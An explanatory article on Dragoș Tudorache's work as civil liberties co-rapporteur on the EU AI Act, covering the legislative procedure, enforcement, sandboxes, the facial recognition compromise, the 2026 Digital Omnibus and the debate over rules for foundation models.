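# Dragoș Tudorache and the EU AI Act: his work as co-rapporteur for the civil liberties committee

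## What a co-rapporteur does, and how Tudorache became one

Dragoș Tudorache is a Romanian lawyer and liberal politician who sat in the European Parliament from 2019 to 2024. He and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, led Parliament's work on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. As co-rapporteurs, they drafted Parliament's version of the law and then negotiated the final text with the EU's member governments. Tudorache held the post for the committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE), and Benifei held it for the committee on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO).

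### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, and the Council, which represents the member governments, then amend and adopt it. Each first works out its own position. In Parliament, a committee appoints a rapporteur to draft amendments to the Commission's text. The other political groups name shadow rapporteurs, who follow the proposal for their groups and negotiate compromise wording with the rapporteur. The committee votes on the result, followed by the full Parliament, called the plenary. The rapporteur then takes the approved position into the trilogue, a closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text. Parliament and the Council must each approve the deal.

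Tudorache explained this in the second half of 2022 in *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said Parliament has "carte blanche" with the Commission's text as long as a majority of the political groups supports the result. His own liberal group, Renew Europe, cast 17 of the 102 votes in the May 2023 committee vote, and three of the 17 were abstentions, according to the roll call in the committee report on the AI Act (European Parliament, 2023). He therefore needed support from the larger groups to his left and right to pass anything.

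For example, Tudorache wanted companies to check for themselves whether a risky AI system met the law's requirements, because outside certification would burden small firms. Other members wanted an outside body to check, as an extra guarantee. He told his interviewer that he would keep arguing for self-assessment, but that his role was to find the balance. The final law allows self-assessment for most of the high-risk systems it lists.

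He also said that Parliament would finish its position by the end of 2022 and that the trilogue would take about a year. Parliament did not finish until June 2023, but the negotiators still reached a deal that December.

### The four levels of risk

The AI Act imposes heavier duties on uses of AI that could do more harm, which lawmakers call a risk-based approach. Tudorache asked his American listeners to picture a pyramid. The law bans the uses at the top, such as social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens by their behaviour. The next level covers high-risk systems, such as software that controls safety in the supply of water, gas or electricity. These are legal, but their makers must document how they work, explain them to users and enter them in an EU database. A smaller third level covers systems for which the only duty is to disclose what they are. The usual example is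 deepfakes, which are synthetic images or recordings that pass for real ones.

Everything else is at the bottom, with no new duties. Tudorache estimated that this group makes up 80 to 90 percent of all AI. When his interviewer, Gregory Allen, described software that inspects factory parts for rust, Tudorache placed it in this group, but added that he was still fighting for a filter in the text that would keep such industrial uses out.

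The Commission put the list of high-risk uses in an annex so that the EU could update it as the technology changed. That made the annex a target for lobbying because, as Tudorache remarked, many interests wanted to be left out of it. The prohibited uses, at the top of the Act's risk pyramid, were even harder to agree on, and the longest dispute about them was over police use of live facial recognition in public places.

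### Why two committees shared the law

At first, LIBE had no part in leading the work. *Artificial intelligence act*, an early European Parliament research briefing, listed Benifei as the only rapporteur and IMCO, provisionally, as the only responsible committee. Several committees objected. In mid-October 2021, six months after the Commission's proposal, Parliament had still not begun work on it, according to *AI regulation* (2021), an article from the German news service Table.Media. On 1 December, the chairs of the political groups split the lead between IMCO and LIBE. Table.Media reported the next day that this ended seven months of dispute.

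LIBE had a good legal claim. The Commission had based most of its proposal on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the internal market and so falls to IMCO. But it used Article 16, which covers the protection of personal data, a LIBE subject, as the basis for limits on police use of real-time remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance as they pass, for example by their faces). The settlement was still political. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, had wanted the legal affairs committee (JURI) to lead. JURI instead got individual articles on transparency, human control and codes of conduct, and eco's *Highlights from the Past Week*, a bulletin from a German internet industry association, described him as somewhat unhappy with that.

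Those articles limited the co-rapporteurs. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) explained that JURI had exclusive competence over transparency requirements and human supervision. Under Parliament's rules, the lead committees must accept an associated committee's amendments on such matters without a vote, so formally Voss's committee wrote Parliament's amendments on human oversight. The procedure file at the end of Parliament's 2023 committee report lists two more associated committees, one for industry and research and one for culture and education. The environment and transport committees gave ordinary opinions.

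Tudorache and Benifei worked under Rule 58, the joint committee procedure. The two committees meet together, with both chairs presiding, and vote jointly on a single draft. Neither rapporteur could submit a draft on his own. The first draft, from April 2022, therefore contained what is described in its explanatory statement as "the points on which the co-Rapporteurs could easily agree". They had agreed to ban predictive policing, the use of AI to forecast who will offend, because it conflicts with the presumption of innocence. They had also agreed to add several uses to the high-risk list, including systems that sort patients by urgency and those that political parties use to sway voters.

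A co-rapporteur who wanted anything beyond that had to table it in his own name, like any other member. Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)*, on a site that compiles Parliament's records, lists 361 amendments under Tudorache's name. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that the two committees debated about 3,000 in all on 30 June 2022, so roughly one in eight bore his name. The count slightly overstates his contribution because the list includes near-duplicates, such as two amendments that reword the same recital in slightly different terms.

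The two co-rapporteurs' priorities did not match what their committees' names might suggest. Tudorache, who spoke for the civil liberties committee, said his big objective "as a liberal politician" was not to stifle innovation. Benifei spoke for the market committee, but his group campaigned hard against biometric surveillance. When their joint work opened in January 2022, both promised rights and innovation together, in statements carried by the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022).

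Parliament has kept the joint-lead arrangement. The seven lost months became an argument for new rules on committee disputes in October 2022, but the same dispute arose three years later over the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that in 2026 simplified parts of the AI Act and postponed some of its duties. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Committees' dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament* that Parliament again confirmed IMCO and LIBE as joint leads. Arba Kokalari, one of the amendment's two rapporteurs, was among the seven members who voted against the AI Act in committee in 2023.

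### From Kosovo to the special committee on AI

Tudorache started out as a judge. In 2000 he began working in Kosovo for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. From 2003 to 2005 he headed the legal department for the United Nations' team of international judges there. He joined the European Commission's office in Bucharest in 2005, where he dealt with legal and anti-corruption matters, and moved to its home affairs department in Brussels in 2007. Back in Romania, he ran the prime minister's chancellery in the technocratic government of Dacian Cioloș and served as interior minister from September 2016 to January 2017. He joined PLUS, a new party, in December 2018 and won his seat in the European Parliament the following year.

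That career had no obvious connection to AI, and Tudorache told his Washington audience that he did not know much about the technicalities. By his account, he read an article while he was interior minister about how AI would change government and how states would have to become something like platforms for services. He later took an interest in technology's growing importance in world politics. He entered Parliament intending to work on the links between AI and geopolitics, and "very much pushed" for a special committee on the subject. He chaired that committee, and once the Commission had proposed the AI Act, he "pitched" to be rapporteur.

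Tudorache is the only source for his motives. The dates fit his account, but it omits the 2021 dispute and so makes events seem simpler than they were. He could not have sought the post until the group chairs gave LIBE half of the lead, because it did not exist before then.

The special committee was AIDA, the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age. Its 33 members elected Tudorache chair by acclamation at their first meeting, in September 2020. He set out his priorities that day in a statement that appears in the European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*. The first was AI that serves citizens' wellbeing, by which he meant both respect for their rights, without bias or discrimination, and thriving business. He also wanted the committee to look at "AI diplomacy" with partners who share the EU's values, and to go beyond regulation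 to a medium- and long-term plan for AI in Europe.

AIDA's members were to study how AI would affect the EU economy, including employment, health, education, farming, defence and energy. They were also to compare how countries outside the EU approached the technology and propose what the EU should do next. They held hearings and workshops for 18 months, but they could not amend the AI Act.

Voss wrote their main product, a non-binding report. In it he called for the EU to set global standards, warned that it had fallen behind in digital investment, and raised concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He also urged the Commission to legislate on AI only through regulations, which apply directly in every member state, so that national rules would not diverge. The committee adopted the report on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Artificial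 intelligence*). The plenary adopted it on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions (parliamentary statement republished by IEU Monitoring, 2022).

A chair runs the meetings, leads delegations (AIDA's went to Washington in November 2021) and speaks for the committee. Tudorache did not handle his own group's line on the report. Renew's shadow rapporteur was Andrus Ansip, a former Estonian prime minister, and its coordinator was Svenja Hahn, a German member. Ansip later abstained when the committees voted on the AI Act. Chairing AIDA did give Tudorache standing. He responded publicly to the Commission's proposal on the day it was published, seven months before he had any formal role in the law. In remarks carried by IEU Monitoring, he called for lighter burdens on start-ups and, "even more importantly", for stronger protection of citizens, including against the use of AI by states. He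 also said that AIDA had been a good place for legislators to educate themselves, which seems a fair assessment.

Some of AIDA's ideas return in Tudorache's later work. According to the official summary in the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, its members asked for consistent enforcement across the EU, and central enforcement became one of his main demands for the AI Act. They also wanted to spare small firms needless paperwork, which Tudorache pursued through regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. As he described it, a bank's supplier might bring in credit-scoring software and learn that it counts as high-risk, while another firm might learn that its product does not and avoid the compliance work. The regulator would pass the lessons on to the people who update the rules.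 He wanted sandboxes at national, regional and city level; the final law requires each member state to set up at least one.

AIDA deserves less credit for the principle that regulation should match risk, because the Commission had based its proposal on that principle eleven months before the committee adopted its report. Tudorache had been talking about allied democracies since his first day as chair, so the report probably reflects a view he already held on that point.

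### The AI Act's stages

- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposes the law.
- 1 December 2021: Parliament's group chairs give the lead to IMCO and LIBE jointly, and Benifei and Tudorache become co-rapporteurs.
- 25 January 2022: the two committees hold their first joint meeting on it.
- April 2022: the co-rapporteurs present their joint draft.
- 6 December 2022: the Council adopts its position.
- 11 May 2023: the two committees adopt their report by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions.
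- 14 June 2023: the plenary adopts Parliament's negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an official tracker, records.
- 8 December 2023: the trilogue ends in a deal, after a last round of more than 37 hours.
- 13 February 2024: the two committees approve the deal by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*.
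- 13 March 2024: the plenary approves it by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.
- 21 May 2024: the Council gives its final approval.
- 13 June 2024: Parliament and Council sign the AI Act into law as Regulation 2024/1689.

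## Central enforcement and the ban on facial recognition: what he sought and what he conceded

The Commission's 2021 proposal left enforcement of the AI Act to the member states, each of which would name its own authority. Tudorache thought this was a mistake and argued for a single European body in his 2022 interview at CSIS. He also tabled amendments to create one.

### One regulator or 27

Tudorache began from the premise that 27 regulators would interpret one law in 27 ways. He said this had already happened with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. National authorities differed in their administrative cultures and in how they saw their own role, so companies' experiences varied widely from country to country.

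He then argued that this hurts firms working across borders, because they cannot tell what they are allowed to do. Gregory Allen, his interviewer, gave the example of a German regulator telling a company that its practice is fine, and the company then discovering that it is liable in France under the same law. Tudorache agreed, saying that companies could not benefit from a single digital market if each country's regulator interpreted its rules separately.

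Governments struggle to hire and keep people who understand AI. His last premise was that 27 governments competing separately for these people would not succeed, whereas a central body could compete with private employers.

Tudorache concluded that a European body should enforce the law. His amendments called it the European AI Center, though he said its name mattered less than its powers. The member states would sit on its board, and AI developers and representatives of AI users would also take part, even in decisions on which uses count as high-risk. He wanted similar central governance for the EU's other new digital laws.

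Tudorache cited no figures or specific cases for the GDPR comparison, but it is reasonable because the GDPR also relies on national regulators. The seats for industry are harder to defend, because companies would have helped decide which of their own products carried legal duties. Tudorache had noticed how many of them wanted to be left off the list.

The governments objected that they already had authorities for this work. In October 2023 the Spanish presidency of the Council sent member states' ambassadors a negotiating note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The note described national market surveillance as "well-functioning" and proposed to keep it for AI systems. The presidency proposed central supervision only for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, and for widely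 used systems built on them. It argued that these were so complex that centralising expertise would be important. The presidency therefore accepted Tudorache's point about expertise, but only for these models and systems. It also wanted to put the new office inside the Commission to avoid the cost of a separate agency.

The final law roughly follows that division. National authorities supervise most AI systems, and the AI Office, a Commission department, supervises general-purpose AI models. A board of member states' representatives coordinates the national authorities. Social Europe's *The AI Act* explains that industry, civil society and academics have an advisory forum. Tudorache had wanted them to have a place in decision-making as well.

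The Office's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026, allowing it to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a New York Times count of about 40 people in the Office's AI safety unit, which was still building technical know-how. Axel Voss, who had wanted the legal affairs committee to lead on the law, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

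These figures cover only one unit of the Office, and tight budgets partly explain them, but they do not support Tudorache's confidence that a central body could compete with private employers. Such a body might hire experts more easily than 27 separate authorities could, but the EU would still have to pay for enough of them.

Other evidence supports Tudorache's case for central enforcement. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 partly because member states were late in setting up their authorities, according to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The same amendment gave the AI Office exclusive authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises and impose fines. National authorities keep responsibility for several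 areas, including critical infrastructure, the courts and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers also promised the Office "adequate resources", subject to the EU's usual budget procedure. Enforcement is therefore closer to Tudorache's 2022 plan than it was when the AI Act passed, although most of it is still national.

### Sandboxes and the bank's credit score

Tudorache also wanted companies to be able to ask a regulator how the law applied to a product before they sold it. The Commission's proposal included regulatory sandboxes, but as "a bit of an afterthought", he said. In the United States, a sandbox usually relaxes a rule. Arizona, for instance, let driverless cars onto its roads under agreed safeguards. His version would instead help a company comply with the rules and allow it to make mistakes during the trial.

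His example of credit-scoring software for banks shows how this would work. Suppose a small company has built such a tool and suspects that the law treats it as high-risk. It takes the tool to the sandbox and shows the regulator what data the software uses and what a bank would do with the score. Together they test it and find that a low score can lead a bank to refuse someone a loan, so the high-risk requirements apply. The company then prepares its documentation and its explanations for the bank, with the regulator available to answer questions.

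The final law lists credit assessment as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, the duties for such systems now start on 2 December 2027. Member states must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, so the company in the example would have at least four months to use one. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, both deadlines fell on 2 August 2026, so a government could have opened its sandbox on the day the duties began.

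Sandboxes caused little conflict. Parliament and the Council agreed on most of the innovation chapter at their second trilogue, in July 2023. Svenja Hahn, who worked on the bill for Renew Europe in the internal market committee, had also made sandboxes a priority, so Tudorache shares the credit with her.

The governments also wanted to let companies test high-risk systems on people in real conditions, outside any sandbox. To win Parliament's agreement, the presidency offered safeguards. A regulator would have to approve each test, tests would last six months and could be extended once, and participants could have their data deleted. But if the regulator did not answer within 45 days, the company could go ahead. The final law allows such testing, and the Omnibus extended it to more products.

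### From a full ban to a list of exceptions

Real-time remote biometric identification compares people's faces or other physical features with a database as they pass a camera. Police could use it to look for a wanted person in a crowd, but the system has to scan everyone else too. Parliament wanted to ban this and predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime.

The Commission had proposed to ban live identification by police in public places, with three exceptions. Police could use it to search for victims of crime, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, and to find suspects in any of 32 kinds of crime. The Commission classed software that assesses a person's risk of offending as high-risk, so police could use it subject to requirements.

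In their joint draft of April 2022, Tudorache and Benifei moved predictive policing to the list of banned practices. The draft covered only points they easily agreed on, and live facial recognition was apparently not one of them. Months later Tudorache told his Washington interviewer that the conversation about it would still be long and difficult, and he described the ban as having "some exceptions for law enforcement".

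Parliament's 2023 position went much further and banned live identification in public places for any purpose, without exceptions. It allowed police to search recorded footage only with a court's permission and in connection with a specific serious crime. Its ban on predictive policing covered forecasts about groups as well as individuals, and minor administrative offences as well as crimes. The plenary confirmed the ban on live identification on 14 June 2023, and the first trilogue began that evening, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

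Tudorache defended this "hard ban" as Parliament's position, but others seem to have pushed for it more than he did. Benifei's group had campaigned on the subject. Hahn, quoted in Renew Europe's *AI Act* (2023), called the committee text a liberal win over "conservative surveillance wishes". In the same statement, Tudorache discussed innovation, fundamental rights and a "mature system" of enforcement, but did not mention facial recognition.

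The conservatives were mainly the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group. In an October 2023 Euronews interview with Fleming-Jones, *EU AI Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks*, Tudorache said that the EPP and other groups thought a ban on police use went too far. He said Parliament's negotiators had to take those views into account because any deal would have to pass Parliament again. This probably weakened the negotiators' position, since the governments could see that many members of Parliament shared their view.

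The governments wanted more exceptions than the Commission had proposed, including one for threats to critical infrastructure. In its October note the presidency suggested a compromise that kept the ban but cut the list of crimes from 32 to 16. Police could search only for victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, and would need a court's approval. The presidency considered predictive policing an important tool and offered to ban it only where officers restricted someone's rights based solely on the software's output.

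Article 5 of the final law, which lists the bans, is close to that compromise. It prohibits live identification by police in public places unless they are

- searching for a missing person or a victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack; or
- looking for a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime.

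A member state must first pass a law allowing these uses. Police then need approval each time, but an independent administrative authority can grant it instead of a court. In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. Parliament's ban had applied to everyone, whereas the final one applies only to law enforcement.

The final ban on predictive policing is narrower too. It covers software that predicts, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human judgement based on facts linked to a crime. Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for the news site Euractiv, told Hendrix (2023), in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, that crime analysis using aggregate data was not banned.

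The governments also won a broad exemption for national security. Bertuzzi said it went further than the EU treaties and would let national courts, instead of the EU's Court of Justice, decide how the exemption applied. Police and migration authorities can register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and in an emergency police can use a high-risk tool before anyone has checked that it meets the requirements.

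Parliament did win some bans that the Commission had not proposed. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Emotion recognition is banned at work and in schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Parliament had also wanted to ban its use by police and border guards. The law also bans using biometric data to sort people by race, political opinion or religion. Bertuzzi described a strong clash with governments on this point.

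Digital rights groups were disappointed. Sarah Chander of EDRi, a network of such groups, acknowledged limited gains but called the deal "mostly a shell" of the law Europe needed. Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* pointed out that the wording was not yet public, and that campaigners had wanted a full ban on emotion recognition. The negotiators replied that they had balanced innovation and protection. In the European Parliament's statement on the deal, Tudorache promised "strong safeguards" against "any abuses of technology by public authorities".

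That promise was too strong, because the Act exempts national security and gives police new leeway to act before getting approval. The final rules on live facial recognition are stricter than the Commission's draft, listing half as many crimes, but Parliament gave up the complete ban it had voted for.

### How he bargained

Tudorache told Euronews that no institution could "negotiate from red line positions" and that "there has to be give and take". He thought the disputes about police, including facial recognition, national security and high-risk systems, could be negotiated "in one go". The presidency proposed the same approach in its October note and offered to classify as high-risk some practices that Parliament wanted to ban. Bundling the issues meant that Parliament could trade the facial recognition ban for concessions on the others.

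In February 2023 a five-hour meeting of shadow rapporteurs ended without a single compromise, which upset the timetable Tudorache and Benifei had set, according to Table.Media's *Negotiations on AI Act continue* (2023). The trilogues began easily in June and July, but in early October the two sides failed to agree on which systems should count as high-risk.

That month Tudorache invited the shadow rapporteurs to dinner without their assistants. Technical talks were moving slowly, and he told Table.Media (*AI-Act*, 2023) that the group would discuss "the political approach for the final round(s)". Assistants do much of the detailed work on a text, so leaving them out kept the conversation on what each group could accept. It also limited the number of people involved while Parliament was divided over police powers.

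After the dinner he said that if the trilogue on 24 October went well, one more in mid-November could conclude the negotiations. The last trilogue began on 6 December, and minutes before it started Benifei was still unsure that it would be the last, according to Eunews (2023).

The negotiators met from 3pm that Wednesday until 1pm on Thursday and settled the rules on foundation models, where Parliament's approach seemed to prevail, Agence Europe reported. During the break, Eunews described a proposal to accept the Council's position on police use almost in full. The negotiators resumed at 9am on Friday and spent the day on the bans and national security, at times examining proposals in separate rooms, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. They reached a deal shortly before midnight. Agence Europe headlined its report on the second session "Victory for the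 EU Council on security issues".

The order of business probably did not help Parliament on the bans, because by Friday it had secured much of what it wanted on models and would have lost that if the talks had collapsed. No public account shows that Tudorache chose the order or explicitly traded one subject for the other, but the outcome fits his view that both sides had to give something up.

Bertuzzi described a messier negotiation than Tudorache, who spoke of give and take. He said the law had come very close to failing and called national governments the biggest lobbyists in Brussels. Some negotiators were so exhausted that they could not remember details discussed twelve hours earlier. Some articles still had no agreed text when the politicians announced their deal, and he expected at least four more weeks of technical work, during which political questions could come up again.

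People like Laura Caroli, Benifei's policy adviser and lead technical negotiator, did that sort of work. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, introduced an interview with her by describing a long, complicated road with unexpected turns, which is closer to Bertuzzi's version than to Tudorache's forecast of a quick finish in November. The co-rapporteurs did not write the law alone. From the first trilogue, staff had a mandate to work on the entire text, and they held four technical meetings with the Council's side in the first half of October 2023. Tudorache said he was waiting for technical teams to work out options on high-risk systems.

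It is less clear how he and Benifei divided the work. They drafted together and both appeared at the final press conference. Tudorache called the October dinner and Benifei's office supplied a lead technical negotiator, but that is too little evidence to show that Tudorache handled the politics and Benifei the text.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Tudorache had left Parliament by the time it reopened the law. His group, Renew Europe, kept the civil liberties committee's co-rapporteur post. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reported that Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the group, became co-rapporteur for the Digital Omnibus alongside Arba Kokalari of the EPP. Kokalari promised to tackle "unnecessary bureaucracy". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament gave its final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to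 57, with 174 abstentions.

The amendment did not change the 2023 deal on facial recognition and predictive policing. It added two bans to Article 5, on AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A company breaks these rules if it sells a system meant to make such material, or one that can foreseeably be used to make it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026).

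The new dates for high-risk systems matter more for what Tudorache negotiated. Duties for the uses listed in the law's annex, including policing, credit and employment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices were postponed to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

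The bans have applied since February 2025. But in the 2023 talks Parliament accepted high-risk requirements for several police tools it had wanted to ban, including emotion recognition and some software that assesses a person's risk of offending. It also accepted a high-risk requirement that police get approval to search recorded footage for a particular suspect, although it had wanted stricter limits. None of these safeguards will apply before December 2027.

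## His case for rules on foundation models

Tudorache was late to support regulating foundation models in the AI Act. In 2022 he thought the duties should fall on whoever gives a piece of AI a risky purpose, and in February 2023 he still expected the law to leave the subject for later. By October he was defending Parliament's rules for these models against national governments.

### A model with no fixed use

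A language model trained on a vast collection of text is an example of a foundation model. It can summarise, translate, answer questions and write code, and firms other than its developer can adapt it to further tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes Parliament's definition, which required a model to be trained on broad data at scale, produce output of a general kind, and be adaptable to many distinct tasks.

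The company then adds a chat window and some filters, and offers the resulting chatbot to the public. The chatbot is a general-purpose AI system, meaning a model plus the software that lets people use it for many purposes. Another firm licenses the same model and builds a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. This tool has one purpose, and the AI Act lists it as high-risk.

The final law calls the language model a general-purpose AI model. The Commission introduced that term in November 2023 with the same meaning as Parliament's "foundation model", according to Kohn and van Neerven's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (2023). The final definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (SpringLex, *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*), an exclusion that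 became important in 2026.

A law that sets duties according to how a system is used can cover the recruitment tool, but the model underneath has no particular use. If lawmakers therefore place no duties on the model's developer, the recruitment firm becomes responsible for training data it has never seen. Treating the model as having every possible use would instead require the developer to prepare for hospitals, courts and schools that may never buy it.

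In 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council proposed exempting general-purpose AI from the law until someone sold or used it for an application that the law covered. The French presidency then proposed some duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in a high-risk system, and the Czech presidency later proposed applying all the high-risk duties to it.

Tudorache's position in 2022 was close to the Slovenian one. He told his CSIS interviewer that a company producing only code that had no effects on the market yet was "regulation free". Liability would move to the company that fed data into the code and gave it a risky purpose, which he called making a "significant change". He agreed that if one company makes generic image-recognition software and another adapts it for a particular use, the second is the right one to regulate.

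### Eleven days in April

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. The following February, Tudorache told Reuters that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, was "not going to be covered" in depth. He was more worried about surveillance than about machines with human-like intelligence. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* reported that members of Parliament were rewriting their text in April and had postponed a committee vote planned for the 26th.

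*Behind EU lawmakers’ challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, by Coulter and Mukherjee, gives the fullest account of the rewriting, drawn from interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks. On 17 April the dozen members drafting the law signed an open letter calling for a world summit on advanced AI. The same day, Tudorache and Benifei proposed that companies with generative systems should disclose the copyrighted material they had used for training. Axel Voss wanted companies to ask rights holders for permission first, but the others rejected this as too restrictive. The group settled its text in 11 days, and Tudorache said he was "positively surprised" at how easily they had agreed.

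The result was Article 28b. Before putting a foundation model on the market, its developer would have to

- identify foreseeable risks, for example to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and reduce them;
- check its training data for suitability and bias;
- make the model perform predictably and securely throughout its life;
- limit and measure its use of energy;
- write documentation and instructions for the firms that build on it, and keep them for ten years;
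- run a quality management system; and
- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Article 28b applied whatever the model's level of risk, and whether a company sold the model alone or inside a product. In the recruitment example, the developer would have had to look for bias before selling the model and give the firm documentation.

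These demands were heavy for the time. The law firm Fieldfisher predicted in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* that models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 would probably have had to be taken off the market immediately if the text had been in force. The day after Parliament's vote in June, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) reported in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* that major developers' practices largely fell short of the draft duties.

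Tudorache's personal contribution to Article 28b is hard to determine. Reuters' sources connect him and Benifei with the copyright proposal but describe the rest as the work of a group. Svenja Hahn, his colleague in Renew Europe, defended the decision not to classify foundation models as high-risk, calling it friendly to innovation.

His explanation for the new rules is also incomplete. In October 2023 he said that ChatGPT "had not really surfaced as a phenomenon" when the Council adopted its position in late 2022. That explains the Council's text but not his own remark in February 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for more than two months. Calls for regulation that spring, from the EU's industry commissioner among others, probably did more to change the plan than the technology alone.

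### Keep the duties, narrow the definition

Tudorache made his case most fully in his October 2023 interview with Fleming-Jones. Some of its steps are missing and have to be supplied:

1. The most powerful models can be used "for good and bad". Tudorache states this.
2. Their developers can prevent some bad uses and defects that firms further along the chain cannot. He does not say this, but the argument needs it.
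3. The law should therefore hold the developers of those models accountable. He states this.
4. Smaller models pose less danger, so the same duties would burden their developers for little benefit. He says only that the rules need "better targeting" because the term had come to include smaller models.
5. Lawmakers should therefore keep the duties and narrow the definition. He states this too, and asks for "technical criteria" to decide which models the rules should cover.

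The argument depends mostly on an unstated claim that developers can do something useful about the risk. The capacity for good and bad uses does not prove much by itself, because a laptop has it too. The claim is plausible for flaws that come from training. If the language model has learned to rate women's applications lower, its developer can examine the data and retrain the model, while the recruitment firm may be able to do little more than test the output. Teichmann (2026) argues this more fully, dividing duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, and concludes that those who train foundation models should have safety and transparency duties.

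Tudorache said Parliament had always intended to focus on powerful models, but Article 28b covered every foundation model. His October position was therefore a concession, though it kept the strongest duties for companies such as OpenAI. He was confident that the rules would survive in some form: "I don't see any scenario in which it disappears."

### The revolt of November 2023

The Spanish presidency was already working on a narrower version. Its draft of 5 November set out two tiers of duties. All developers of foundation models would have to document their models' performance and limits and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic (society-wide) risks and submit to audits. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that two days later the presidency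 proposed giving the Commission sole power to enforce some of these duties, with adversarial testing of "high-impact" models. In such tests, a team acts as an attacker to find weaknesses.

The presidency wanted the Commission to set the criteria for the top tier within 18 months of the law taking effect. Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself, so that elected legislators would decide.

On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy objected to any rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. On 18 November, the three governments circulated a joint paper, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarised.

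The governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. They therefore wanted the law to regulate general-purpose systems and their uses, and to leave the models to a code of conduct based on principles agreed by the G7. Developers would publish a technical sheet on each model, with its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines. The governments called this mandatory self-regulation, but authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code.

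Two European AI start-ups, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had pressed for something like this. They feared that regulation would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese companies, which had more computing power, money, data and staff. They were only beginning to catch up; Aleph Alpha had recently secured a funding commitment of $500 million. On this view, tiers for models were also a "regulation within regulation" that undermined the law's risk-based approach.

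The governments' argument suits the recruitment tool. Harm to an applicant depends on what an employer does with the ranking, and the same model might harmlessly summarise minutes elsewhere. The argument works less well when a flaw in the model passes into every product built on it, because each firm would then have to find the flaw separately. And when someone asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack, no firm has chosen that application, so a law about applications has little to regulate. Tudorache had held much the same view as the governments a year earlier, so he could hardly dismiss their premise as unreasonable.

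The objection about competition applies more to Article 28b than to the Spanish proposal, whose stricter tier would have covered mainly the largest developers, most of them outside Europe. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, argued for tiers on these grounds, as she thought they would let competitors to the big companies emerge. European industry was also divided. Stanford CRFM, a research centre on foundation models, noted that developers in the trade association DigitalEurope opposed two tiers, while the DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller firms, wanted requirements for models. Many smaller firms build on other companies' models and have little power to negotiate their contracts.

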